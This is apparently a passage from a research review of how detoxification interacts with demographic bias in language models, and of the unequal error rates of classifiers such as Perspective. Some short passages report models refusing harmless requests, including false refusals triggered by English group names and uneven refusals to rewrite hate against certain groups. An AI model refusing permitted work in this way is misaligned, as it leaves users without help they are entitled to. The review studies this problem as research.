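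Zhang and colleagues call these false refusals and attribute them to the English words for the groups rather than to any harmful request. The contrast with Swahili supports the claim that English words set off the refusals, but it is less clear that the refusals were mistakes. Asking a model to complete a sentence about what a whole group is known for invites a stereotype, and another language model judged 43 per cent of GPT-5.2's English completions to be stereotyped. Some refusals may therefore have prevented text that a safety rule is meant to stop, though only for some of the groups and only in English.

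## Why less toxicity does not mean less demographic bias

Detoxification can make a model less offensive while the model still treats demographic groups differently, and it can even widen the difference. This can happen because toxicity is a property of a single text, whereas demographic bias is a difference between the distributions of text a model generates for different groups.

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, express both as formulas. If t(x) is the probability that a text x is toxic, a model's toxicity is the average

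T = Σ p(x)t(x).

For bias, they compare what the model writes about group A with what it writes about group B, using the total variation distance

D = ½ Σ |p(x | A) − p(x | B)|.

D is 0 if the model writes every text equally often about both groups, and 1 if it never writes the same text about both. D is also the most that the probability of any set of texts differs between the groups.

### Polite text can be biased

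Suppose a model writes equally often about women and men, and always politely. It mentions a job in nursing in 9.8 per cent of its texts about women and 0.2 per cent of its texts about men. Its toxicity is zero, yet 98 per cent of the nurses it mentions are women, and D is at least 0.096. A toxicity filter would accept every text, so it would not reduce this bias.

Yang and colleagues give a similar pair of sentences, in which the man "was known as an experienced doctor" and the woman "as a beautiful nurse". Neither sentence is toxic, but the difference between them shows gender bias. A model can also be toxic without being biased if it insults everyone equally.

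Even a perfect toxicity filter can increase D. Suppose a model answers half of the prompts about each group with the same insult, and in the other half calls every man a doctor and every woman a nurse. D is 0.5 because both groups receive the same insult half of the time. Once a filter removes the insult, the two sets of texts have nothing in common and D rises to 1. But if the model insults only women, half of the time, and otherwise writes the same texts about everyone, the filter lowers D from 0.5 to 0. The effect of detoxification on bias therefore depends on whether the toxic texts were part of the difference between the groups.

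D also counts harmless differences, such as "she" in texts about women and "he" in texts about men, so a D of zero is not a sensible goal. Computing D exactly would also require adding up the probabilities of all possible texts, which is impossible. Yang and colleagues use two approximations instead. Local bias compares the model's next-word probabilities after paired prompts, such as "The man was known for" and "The woman was known for". Global bias compares a property of the finished texts, such as average regard or the share with negative sentiment.

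Demographic bias can also be measured as a difference in toxicity between groups, and a lower toxicity rate does limit this kind of bias. If no group has a toxicity rate above 1 per cent, the gap between two groups cannot exceed 1 percentage point. But a low toxicity rate does not limit differences in the occupations or praise each group is given, or in how often each group appears.

### Gap or ratio

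Even when researchers compare only toxicity rates, their conclusion can depend on how they compare the rates. In a hypothetical example, a model writes equally often about two groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Average | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before detoxification | 2% | 6% | 4% | 4 points | 3 |
| After detoxification | 0.2% | 3% | 1.6% | 2.8 points | 15 |

Detoxification reduced toxicity for both groups and narrowed the gap between them, but it removed nine-tenths of the toxic texts about group A and only half of those about group B. Group B's share of all toxic texts therefore rose from 75 to 94 per cent. Whether bias appears to have fallen or increased fivefold depends on whether one reports the gap or the ratio between the groups.

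The gap shows how many extra toxic texts group B receives, here 280 instead of 400 per 10,000. It suits questions about the total amount of harm, but it tends to shrink whenever toxicity falls sharply, even if the method works much better for one group. It widens only if the group with the lower rate loses more percentage points than the other.

The ratio shows whether a method protected both groups equally, because it stays the same if the method removes the same share of toxic texts for each group. The ratio becomes unreliable when toxic texts are rare. In a sample of 1,000 texts per group, the new rates would produce about 2 and 30 toxic texts. The smaller count could easily be anything from 0 to 5, so the measured ratio could be as low as 6, or have no finite value if the count is 0.

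Ratios also depend on whether one counts toxic or harmless texts. The share of harmless texts rises from 98 to 99.8 per cent for group A and from 94 to 97 per cent for group B. The ratio of those shares falls from 1.04 to 1.03, which looks like an improvement. Publishing each group's rate avoids the problem because readers can then calculate whichever comparison they need.

### Toxicity and bias on the same outputs

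Yang and colleagues tested whether detoxification increases bias by measuring toxicity and bias on the same outputs of GPT-2 Large. For gender, they took 175 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that contained a gendered word and swapped the word in a second version of each, such as "sister" for "brother". For dialect, they used 2,019 pairs of prompts in African American English and standard American English, and generated 25 continuations per prompt.

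Among the existing methods Yang and colleagues compared, DExperts, which steers with a toxic and a non-toxic model, reduced toxicity most. On the gender prompts, toxicity probability fell from 71.4 to 19.7 per cent, but the difference in regard between the paired prompts rose from 0.81 to 0.87. On the dialect prompts, it rose from 3.30 to 5.26. They conclude that detoxified models make social bias worse.

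The dialect result supports this conclusion much better than the gender result. In separate tests on gender, the difference in regard typically varied by several tenths of a point or more between runs, so a rise of 0.06 could be noise. Two other methods, PPLM and DAPT (further training on non-toxic text), slightly reduced the regard difference on the gender prompts.

The toxicity figures for each dialect show the problem of gaps and ratios in real data. Yang and colleagues developed two versions of a method called UDDIA, one that only reduces toxicity and one that also reduces bias.

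| Method | Toxicity probability, standard English | Toxicity probability, AAE | Gap (points) | Ratio | Regard difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 73.5% | 83.9% | 10.4 | 1.14 | 3.30 |
| DAPT | 40.8% | 48.9% | 8.1 | 1.20 | 4.45 |
| DExperts | 18.2% | 29.8% | 11.6 | 1.64 | 5.26 |
| UDDIA, toxicity only | 21.1% | 33.1% | 12.0 | 1.57 | 4.63 |
| UDDIA, toxicity and bias | 10.2% | 23.9% | 13.7 | 2.34 | 4.61 |

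Every method reduced toxicity in both dialects but raised the ratio and the regard difference. The gap widened in three of the four cases, partly because of the metric. Toxicity probability counts a prompt as toxic if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, so it can hardly rise once it is near 100 per cent. If every continuation in a dialect had the same independent chance of being toxic, the combined method would reduce the rate for single texts from 5.2 to 0.4 per cent in standard English and from 7.0 to 1.1 per cent in AAE. The gap would shrink from 1.9 to 0.7 points, but the ratio would still rise from about 1.4 to 2.5. The finding that AAE benefited proportionally less is therefore more secure than the finding that the gap grew.

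These scores come from Perspective, which tends to overrate the toxicity of African American English. Some of the remaining difference may therefore come from the classifier rather than the text.

### Reducing both at once

UDDIA reduces toxicity and bias with one objective. It tries to make the text reveal as little as possible about an attribute a, such as gender or toxicity. The measure is mutual information, which for a single next word x is

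I = Σ p(x) Σ p(a | x) ln [p(a | x)/p(a)],

where the outer sum runs over words and the inner one over the values of the attribute. Take gender, with a prior p(a) of one half for each value. If "nurse" points to a woman with probability 0.9, the inner sum is 0.37. If "teacher" does so with probability 0.6, it is only 0.02. At equal probability, "nurse" therefore adds about 18 times as much to the penalty. For toxicity, the method sets the prior for "toxic" close to zero, so that it pushes the model towards non-toxic text instead of an even mixture.

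UDDIA estimates how strongly a word suggests a gender by comparing its numerical representation with those of seed words such as "he" and "she". It intervenes only when the next-word probabilities for the two genders differ by more than a set amount. For toxicity, it uses PPLM's classifier at every step, but adjusts a small set of constants inside the model instead of the stored history that PPLM changes. If the finished text's perplexity is too high, UDDIA generates it again with a weaker intervention.

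On the gender prompts, the combined method did better than DExperts on both toxicity and bias. Toxicity probability fell to 10.0 per cent, the regard difference fell from 0.81 to 0.24, and perplexity fell slightly below that of plain GPT-2. The version that only reduced toxicity left 28.3 per cent of prompts toxic and raised the regard difference to 1.14. Adding an explicit bias objective therefore seems to have mattered, and it did not weaken detoxification.

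The toxicity comparison between genders is less clear. Yang and colleagues report a figure that appears to be the share of pairs in which only one of the two prompts produced a toxic continuation. It corresponds to 36 of the 175 pairs for plain GPT-2, 35 for DExperts and 27 for the combined method. The number of prompts that produced toxic continuations fell much more, from 250 of 350 to 69 and then to 35. As a result, the share of those prompts whose counterpart was harmless rose from about one in seven with plain GPT-2 to about three in four with the combined method. Some of these mismatches are due to chance, because a rare event seldom happens twice in the same pair. The figure also doesn't include which gender fared worse, so it can't be used to determine whether the bias fell.

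For dialect, the combined method lowered toxicity the most but left a larger regard difference than plain GPT-2. Equalising words can also produce nonsense. In one example, a version that only reduced bias continued "The man worked as" with "a waitress at a bar", followed by "she said". UDDIA is also slow, taking 0.70 seconds per token compared with 0.05 for GPT-2.

### Three mitigations on six prompt sets

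Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *ROBBIE*, tested whether such results hold across different prompts. Their suite combines RealToxicityPrompts and BOLD with four other sets:

- Regard has 60 short templates, such as "The woman worked as".
- HolisticBiasR inserts hundreds of other descriptions of people into those templates, giving about 214,000 prompts.
- ToxiGen has 431 prompts written by GPT-3 for research on implicit hate speech.
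- AdvPromptSet has about 200,000 prompts taken mostly from online comments that contain identity terms and potentially toxic words.

A regard classifier scores the continuations of the two templated sets, and toxicity classifiers score the rest. RealToxicityPrompts has no labels for demographic groups, so it can measure the overall toxicity rate but not demographic bias.

For the other five, Esiobu and colleagues calculate a BiasScore, which they describe as the percentage of groups whose rate of toxic or negative texts is above the overall rate for the prompt set. The ideal value is zero. In practice, they estimate a 95 per cent confidence interval for each group's rate and count the group if the upper end is above the overall rate. A group therefore counts as disadvantaged unless there is enough evidence that its rate is below the overall rate.

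This makes the score hard to interpret. If a model treated all groups alike, the upper end of a group's interval would lie above the overall rate for about 97 groups in 100, and the model would get almost the worst possible score. The score also does not reflect how far a group is above average, and it rises when a smaller sample widens the intervals.

Esiobu and colleagues tried three mitigations on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and two of them on the 175-billion-parameter chatbot BlenderBot 3. Prompting adds an instruction to behave well. Self-debiasing runs the model a second time with a sentence that encourages biased text, then suppresses the words this sentence makes more likely. Adversarial triggering, which they used only on GPT-2, puts a specially chosen string of words before the prompt.

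| Model and mitigation | Prompt set | Toxic or negative texts | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, self-debiasing | BOLD | 0.35% → 0.10% | 72% → 44% |
| GPT-2, self-debiasing | ToxiGen | 11.9% → 6.3% | 71% → 64% |
| GPT-2, triggering | ToxiGen | 11.9% → 17.2% | 71% → 57% |
| GPT-2, prompting | Regard | 25.1% → 20.3% | 67% → 83% |
| BlenderBot 3, prompting | HolisticBiasR | 29.7% → 19.5% | 79% → 72% |
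| BlenderBot 3, prompting | ToxiGen | 19.3% → 17.7% | 64% → 79% |
| BlenderBot 3, self-debiasing | BOLD | 0.57% → 1.60% | 72% → 88% |

Toxicity and bias changed in the same direction in some tests but not in others. Self-debiasing reduced toxic and negative text from GPT-2 on all five prompt sets, by 46 per cent on average, and GPT-2's BiasScore fell or stayed the same on each. The same method increased BlenderBot 3's toxicity on BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts. Prompting reduced toxic and negative text from BlenderBot 3 on every set but made GPT-2 more toxic on all four sets that measure toxicity.

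The changes in average toxicity are better evidence than the changes in BiasScore. Regard covers only six groups, so the rise from 67 to 83 per cent means that one more group counted as disadvantaged. The large fall on BOLD may be due to a shortage of toxic texts. With one continuation per prompt, a rate of 0.10 per cent would give only about 24 toxic texts across 25 groups. A group without any gets a confidence interval of zero and automatically counts as not disadvantaged. On BlenderBot 3, some of the self-debiasing tests used only a tenth of the prompts, which may have raised those BiasScores.

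Human ratings didn't fully match the automatic results. Raters found that triggering reduced bias in GPT-2, but saw less evidence that self-debiasing did. They also found that all the mitigations could reduce bias in BlenderBot 3, even where the BiasScore had risen.

Triggers may reduce bias partly by changing the topic of the text. When Yang and colleagues used them, GPT-2 continued prompts about women and men with phrases from medical papers, such as "a mean plasma level of 0.5%". Such text is similar for both groups but useless as a description of either.

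### Implicit hate and flattering stereotypes

A detoxification method may also miss harm that contains no offensive words. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar (2026) repeated the DExperts experiment with the smallest GPT-2 and added a test on ToxiGen, whose prompts suggest stereotypes about 13 minority groups without using slurs. They generated one continuation per prompt and counted it as safe if Perspective scored it below 0.5.

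DExperts raised the share of safe continuations from 95.8 to 100 per cent on RealToxicityPrompts, but the share was 98.5 per cent on ToxiGen. Surana and colleagues conclude that DExperts protects less well against implicit hate, probably because its toxic model was trained on openly abusive comments.

The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment cannot confirm it because Surana and colleagues did not run plain GPT-2 on ToxiGen. If 20 per cent of its continuations there were toxic, a fall to 1.5 per cent would be a larger improvement than the one on RealToxicityPrompts. The ToxiGen continuations were also longer, with up to 30 tokens instead of 20, so they had more chances to include something toxic. However, Perspective is poor at recognising implicit hate, so the true failure rate could be well above 1.5 per cent.

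A test with a single attempt per prompt can easily miss rare toxic outputs, so the perfect score on RealToxicityPrompts does not show that DExperts never produces them. In the older results, DExperts produced a toxic continuation for 12.8 per cent of non-toxic prompts when it had 25 attempts at each, or about one toxic text in 180 if all attempts were equally risky. Surana and colleagues did not compare results between groups, so their study shows a possible weakness in detoxification but does not measure bias.

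A model can also avoid insulting one group while still praising another. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In one task, the models had to fill a blank in a sentence with one of several listed groups. For caste, they refused 8.7 per cent of the prompts with a negative description, such as "polluted", but only 1.0 per cent of those with a positive one, such as "pure". For race, the rates were 13.6 and 3.4 per cent. When the models did answer, they almost always chose the stereotypical group.

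A sentence that calls a Brahmin pure contains no insult, so a toxicity filter is not meant to block it. But if a model describes only Brahmins, traditionally the highest caste, in this way, its output implies that everyone else is less pure. A filter that removes only the negative statements in a stereotype leaves this pattern in place.

The size of the effect outside this task is uncertain because the models had to pick from a list and could give a neutral answer only by refusing. Kumar and colleagues, of the AI security company Enkrypt AI, also claim that models counter stereotypes when a question is openly about bias. Their figures contradict this for decisions about authority and resources, where the models that answered chose the stereotypical option 98 per cent of the time.

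Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, suggest how safer models can keep such associations. They found that models trained to follow human values looked unbiased on explicit tests but showed more racial stereotypes in word-association tasks than models without this training. When the context was ambiguous, the trained models did not represent race in their early layers, which probably kept their safeguards from activating. Making the models more aware of race reduced the stereotypes.

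Models can also refuse to detoxify hate against some groups more often than hate against others. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful text in a harmless form. They refused most often when the hate targeted a nationality, religion or political ideology. These refusals keep toxic text out of the output, but they also deny help more often to people who want to clean up abuse of those groups.

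### Filtering for bias directly

If a toxicity score measures the wrong thing, a developer can filter for bias instead. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *BiasFilter* with a reward model for fairness. They collected answers to prompts about age, gender, race and religion, had GPT-4 rate how stereotyped each was, and paired the most and least stereotyped answers to the same prompt. After human checks, about 4,200 pairs remained for training and testing.

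BiasFilter works like best-of-*n* in stages. In the main test, it generates 128 tokens at a time, scores up to eight candidate continuations, and keeps the best four to extend. It repeats this up to 512 tokens, then returns the highest-scoring text. Because it needs only the model's output, it also works with models available only through an online service.

With the filter, GPT-4o's average bias score on continuation tasks fell from 10.4 to 6.7 for gender, from 11.6 to 8.4 for religion, and from 13.9 to 12.1 for race. In multi-turn conversations, the share that GPT-4 judged biased fell in all six task types, for example from 57.0 to 41.2 per cent in one and from 93.3 to 82.4 per cent in another. The filter did not always help, and for one version of Qwen2.5 the bias score for religion rose from 18.7 to 19.3. It did not make GPT-4o's wording more repetitive, as Distinct-2 rose slightly on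 the continuation tasks, from 0.45 to 0.46.

Much of this evidence is circular, because GPT-4 supplied the initial training ratings and also graded the final results. The filter may have learned GPT-4's preferences as well as fairness. Regard, which comes from a separate classifier, usually rose too, but Cheng and colleagues report its average and not the difference between groups. If regard rose from 0.40 to 0.60 for men and from 0.30 to 0.40 for women, the average would improve while the gap doubled.

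The same problem affects the bias score. GPT-4 rates each text separately for stereotypes, so the method addresses instance harms but can miss distributional ones. Cheng and colleagues also note that their data do not cover toxicity, so a developer who wants to filter out both stereotypes and toxicity would have to combine two filters.

### Whether a score on single texts can fix a pattern

In the example of the polite model, 98 per cent of the texts about nurses are about women. If a toxicity classifier gives texts about male and female nurses the same distribution of scores, as an unbiased one should, no method that selects texts by their scores alone can change that percentage on average. A threshold filter rejects the same share of both groups, and best-of-*n* is as likely to pick a given text about a male nurse as one about a female nurse.

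A score can correct the pattern if it takes gender into account and the developer already knows how often each kind of text occurs. For example, the filter could accept every text about a male nurse and a random one in 49 of those about a female nurse, so that half the accepted texts would be about men. But it would accept only 4 per cent of all texts about nurses, so the system would need 25 attempts on average to produce each accepted text. The filter would also reject 48 out of 49 texts about female nurses although nothing is wrong with them.

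The correction would also work only for that model. If the developer replaced it with a model that already wrote half its nurses as men, the same filter would raise that share to 98 per cent. Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature could also upset the balance, though by less. The developer would have to measure the distribution again after every change of this kind.

UDDIA partly avoids this problem by changing word probabilities instead of rejecting finished texts. Yang and colleagues still built a comparison between groups into its gender score, through the seed words and the equal priors, whereas BiasFilter has no such comparison.

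Other corrections work across many outputs. A system could keep a running count of how often it has described men and women as nurses and adjust its later choices. It could also draw the gender at random before generating the text and instruct the model to use it. This produces the intended shares without rejecting any outputs, as long as the model follows the instruction. Either way, the developer has to choose a target, such as equal shares or the shares in the actual workforce, and know in advance which groups and roles to count.

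## Audits of the classifiers that measure toxicity, sentiment and regard

Almost every experiment on detoxification or demographic bias relies on a classifier to label texts as toxic or negative. If the classifier makes more mistakes on text by or about one group, those mistakes can look like bias in the language model. Researchers have found unequal errors in toxicity classifiers since 2018, including in the newest audits. Tests of regard and sentiment classifiers have been much smaller.

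### How a good classifier can mislead

Suppose a classifier detects 90 per cent of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. If 10 per cent of 10,000 texts are toxic, it flags 900 toxic texts and 180 harmless ones, so 83 per cent of its flags are correct. If only 0.5 per cent are toxic, it flags 45 toxic texts and 199 harmless ones, so only 18 per cent are correct. Detoxified models produce few toxic texts, as in the second case, which helps explain why Welbl and colleagues found so many false positives among the texts that Perspective scored highest.

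For a comparison between groups, let t be the true share of toxic texts about a group, d the share of toxic texts that the classifier detects, and f its false positive rate. It flags dt of the texts correctly and f(1 − t) wrongly, so the measured toxicity rate is

m = f + (d − f)t.

Suppose 2 per cent of a language model's texts about each of two groups are toxic, and the classifier detects 90 per cent of the toxic texts for each group. If its false positive rate is 3 per cent for group A and 10 per cent for group B, the measured toxicity rates are 4.7 and 11.6 per cent. The measured rates differ by about 7 percentage points, although the model produces toxic text about both groups at the same rate.

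Detoxification can't remove this gap. If a method eliminated every toxic text, the measured rates would still be 3 and 10 per cent. The ratio between them would rise from 2.4 to 3.3, so a researcher who compared ratios would wrongly conclude that detoxification had made the model more biased.

Unequal detection can also hide a real difference between groups. Suppose 2 per cent of the texts about group A and 6 per cent of those about group B are toxic, and the false positive rate is 1 per cent for both. If the classifier detects 90 per cent of the toxic texts about A but only 30 per cent of those about B, perhaps because those texts contain no slurs, the measured rates are 2.8 per cent for A and 2.7 per cent for B.

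A researcher who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

t = (m − f)/(d − f).

The correction is very sensitive to f when toxic text is rare. For group B in the first example, estimating f at 9 per cent instead of 10 gives a true rate of 3.2 per cent, and estimating it at 11 per cent gives 0.8 per cent. To estimate f to within one percentage point, people would have to identify about 3,500 harmless texts about that group, and these would have to resemble the texts the model writes.

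### Identity terms and dialect

Jigsaw's own researchers published one of the first audits in 2018. Dixon and colleagues found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" were scored as toxic just for naming an identity, as Hartmann and colleagues recount in their 2026 review of Perspective. To measure the problem, Dixon's team proposed artificial test sentences in which a researcher can change the identity term and keep everything else the same.

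*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises two 2019 studies of how classifiers treat African American English (AAE). Sap and colleagues found that features of AAE correlated with toxicity labels in widely used data sets. Models trained on these data were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in AAE or written by people who identified themselves as African American. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five sets of annotated tweets, and every classifier predicted abuse substantially more often in AAE than in standard American English.

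Tweets in the two dialects may also differ in content, so a higher rate of flags does not necessarily mean a higher false positive rate. Sap and colleagues had better evidence of a fault in the labels. When they told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. In 2022, Sap and colleagues also found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on such annotators' labels would wrongly flag more text by Black writers and miss more of the abuse directed at them.

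At least one widely used open classifier still rates tweets in African American English (AAE) as more toxic, on average, than tweets in standard English. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, which was trained on comments released by Jigsaw, on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. The average identity hate score was low for both dialects but almost nine times as high for AAE (0.046 versus 0.005).

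Ghimire also reports a higher false positive rate for AAE at almost every threshold, but assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. No one labelled them, so some of the difference could come from real insults. A pair of test sentences gives cleaner evidence. A sentence about a "Christian guy" pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68, while the same sentence about a "Muslim guy" scored 0.90, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second.

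### Commercial services

With human-labelled data, an audit can measure false positives and missed hate separately. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 on four such data sets, each half hateful and half harmless. The table gives the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged, then the share of hateful texts missed, for three of the services.

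| Data set | Perspective | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (long online comments) | 3.3% / 20.9% | 7.5% / 8.1% | 58.4% / 1.8% |
| HateXplain (short, explicit hate) | 42.3% / 20.6% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 76.8% / 4.0% |
| SBIC (implicit hate and stereotypes) | 21.8% / 55.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| ToxiGen (mostly machine-written implicit hate) | 1.2% / 75.4% | 7.2% / 51.9% | 39.1% / 35.5% |

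Perspective's false positive rate ranges from 1.2 to 42.3 per cent, so no single correction factor will work for the measured toxicity of a model's output. Even its good result on Civil Comments depends on the share of toxic texts in the test set. Half of those texts are toxic, and about 96 per cent of the ones Perspective flags are toxic. If only 1 per cent of the texts were toxic and the error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in five would be right.

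The good result is also weak evidence that Perspective measures toxicity correctly, because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also released Civil Comments. Hartmann and colleagues point out in their 2026 review that the labels in such tests usually follow the same scheme as Perspective's training data. A classifier can reproduce that scheme accurately even if the scheme produces wrong labels for text in a particular dialect.

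Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, but its AUC was 83 per cent, meaning that it had an 83 per cent chance of scoring a random hateful text above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A lower threshold would therefore have caught more of the hateful texts, but it would also have flagged more harmless ones.

These error rates make the ToxiGen result of Surana and colleagues harder to interpret. In their test, Perspective flagged 1.5 per cent of DExperts' continuations. If Perspective had the same error rates there as in the 2024 audit, the formula puts the true rate at about 1.3 per cent. If it produced no false positives, the true rate would be about 6 per cent.

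OpenAI's service had the highest AUC on ToxiGen, at 87 per cent. Its accuracy of 70 per cent implies that it missed about 54 per cent of the hateful text, but the published miss rate is 33 per cent.

Hartmann and colleagues also calculated an AUC for each target group, using test sets in which half of the texts were about the group and half came from the whole data set. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored 90 per cent for women but only 75 for Black people, 73 for LGBTQIA+ people and 72 for Latino people. Google's service did much worse, and flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

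Unlike some other audits, a 2021 test by Röttger and colleagues found no systematic bias in Perspective against particular groups. They used HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to expose specific errors, and Perspective occasionally over-flagged sentences about some groups. However, HateCheck contains no dialect and no implicit hate, and Perspective did badly on slurs that a group had reclaimed.

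### Other countries and languages

Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, looked for errors that lists of Western identity terms would miss. They collected 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines and, for each country, identified words that were unusually common in the tweets Perspective scored as toxic. They then inserted the nouns among these words into 33 template sentences and measured how the scores changed.

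In one audit's examples, "You are a Tamilian!" gets a toxicity score of 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" gets 0.17. A sentence containing an abusive Hindi word scores 0.10, but the same sentence with the English equivalent scores 0.97. The classifier could therefore flag Indian users' harmless posts and miss abuse aimed at them.

Ghosh and colleagues checked their findings with 25 raters in each country. Raters in India found the words suspected of causing false positives no more offensive than words that hardly affected the score. Raters in Nigeria found the suspected words more offensive than expected, so some of what looked like errors from outside the country were less clearly errors to people living there.

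Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

The most recent audit, by Sabadin and colleagues, covers five open systems, from a keyword list to two multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. It uses test cases in which hateful and harmless sentences share the same striking words. In HateCheck, for example, "queer" appears both in an insult and in "We fought hard for queer rights." Sabadin and colleagues compared each system's AUC with the accuracy of a native-speaking annotator on the same cases. The system did reliably worse than the annotator in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs.

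More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, which widened the gap between the best- and worst-served languages. The test cases are deliberately difficult, so error rates on everyday text would probably be lower. The audit also shows that false positive rates alone are a poor measure of fairness, because a system that flags nothing in a language it cannot process has a false positive rate of zero there but protects none of its speakers.

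### The regard classifier

*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced regard because sentiment tools can miss social judgements. For example, two popular tools rated the sentence "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral.

"The Woman Worked as a Babysitter" (Sheng et al., 2019) introduced a regard classifier. Three annotators judged 360 generated texts, in which "XYZ" replaced the name of the group. The 302 texts that a majority rated positive, neutral or negative were kept, with 212 used to train the classifier, 60 to develop it and only 30 to test it. Agreement on the three categories was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.67, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

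The classifier was right about 78 or 79 per cent of the time. The test used only 30 texts, so by chance alone its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 62 to 90 per cent. The test also left out texts that the annotators could not place in one of the three categories, so ordinary model output may be harder to classify. A later version reached 84 per cent, according to Esiobu and colleagues.

Thirty texts about six groups leave about five per group, far too few to measure accuracy for each, though a difference in accuracy between groups could matter a great deal. Dhamala and colleagues measured a gap of 4.8 percentage points in negative regard between men and women at the highest temperature they tested. A classifier whose false positive rate was six or seven points higher for men would produce that gap even if negative regard were equally common in the model's texts about both.

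Later checks were more encouraging. In *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (2020), people gave 7,200 regard labels to generated sentences, three per sentence, and the shares they rated positive, neutral and negative were similar to the classifier's. Errors on individual texts can cancel out in such shares. This is acceptable when comparing groups only if the errors cancel out equally for each group. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021) also found reasonable agreement between human labels and both regard and sentiment classifiers.

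### Sentiment tools and the ToxiGen classifier

Sheng and colleagues also tested VADER, the sentiment tool later used by Dhamala and colleagues and by Das and Balke. The table shows Spearman correlations, which measure how well two rankings agree, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Comparison | Prompts such as "was known for" | Prompts such as "worked as" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment and human regard | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
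| VADER and human sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| VADER and human regard | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

VADER is least reliable on texts about occupations, which much of the research on gender stereotypes relies on. This is only partly due to flaws in VADER. People's own ratings of sentiment and regard also differ more from each other on these texts (first row), because a sentence can describe a low-status job in neutral words.

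Other sentiment tools did about as well. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019) compared three tools with human ratings of 100 generated sentences and found correlations of 0.79 for a classifier based on the language model BERT, 0.75 for Google's service and 0.67 for a word list. Human ratings also confirmed that the paper's method reduced sentiment bias, so these tools can detect at least some real improvements.

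These correlations don't show whether a tool is equally accurate for each dialect. The closest evidence comes from emotion classifiers. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), SpanEmo had a false positive rate of 25 per cent on texts with few features of African American English (AAE) and 60 per cent on texts with many. The best models in the study wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in AAE, and wrongly detected joy less often. GPT-4o-mini missed joy in AAE texts about four times as often as in general American English. A sentiment tool with similar errors would make AAE output look more negative than it is.

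Esiobu and colleagues used the ToxiGen classifier for most of their toxicity scores. Its developers report an AUC of 93 per cent on their own validation data, and it did better than an older hate speech model on three sets of text written by people. Perspective's developers report an AUC of up to 97.7 per cent on a private English test set. The AUC of 83 per cent in the 2024 audit shows how much worse a classifier can do on another kind of text.

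An AUC is also of limited use when hardly any text is toxic. The ToxiGen classifier flagged only 0.35 per cent of GPT-2's continuations on BOLD, so its false positive rate there must have been very low. Every flag could still have been wrong, because a false positive rate of 0.35 per cent would be enough to produce them all.

### Perspective's changes and closure

Error rates can also change over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored old texts with newer versions of Perspective. The paper's counts show that the number of toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts fell by 46 per cent, not 49 per cent. Of the 25,000 full sentences in the set that originally scored at least 0.75, only 5,228 still did.

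Changes to the toxicity classifier affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, scored each model when it was added and kept the result. When HELM had been running for about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of its 37 models. Toxicity rates changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd on the same texts.

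Changes to Perspective also distorted comparisons between detoxification methods. To save work, researchers often copied older methods' results from earlier papers and scored only their own outputs. Later versions of Perspective usually gave lower scores, so the newest method gained an unearned advantage. For example, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.33 to 0.24 within months of publication. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored all the methods together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than in the original comparison.

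Jigsaw had good reasons to update the classifier, since slurs and coded language change, but it documented the updates poorly. It kept no public record of versions. It announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not cover all of them. Researchers therefore could not tell which version had produced a published score, or whether a later drop in false positives for one group of people came from the language model or the classifier.

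A review by Hartmann and colleagues, published in April 2026, covers 241 papers, of which 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter the models' training data. Some projects did both. If Perspective wrongly treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity, a model trained on the filtered data will write the word less often, and Perspective will then give the model a lower toxicity score. The human ratings that Welbl and colleagues collected suggest that such scores still reflect a real fall in toxicity, but the ratings cannot show which harmless texts are missing.

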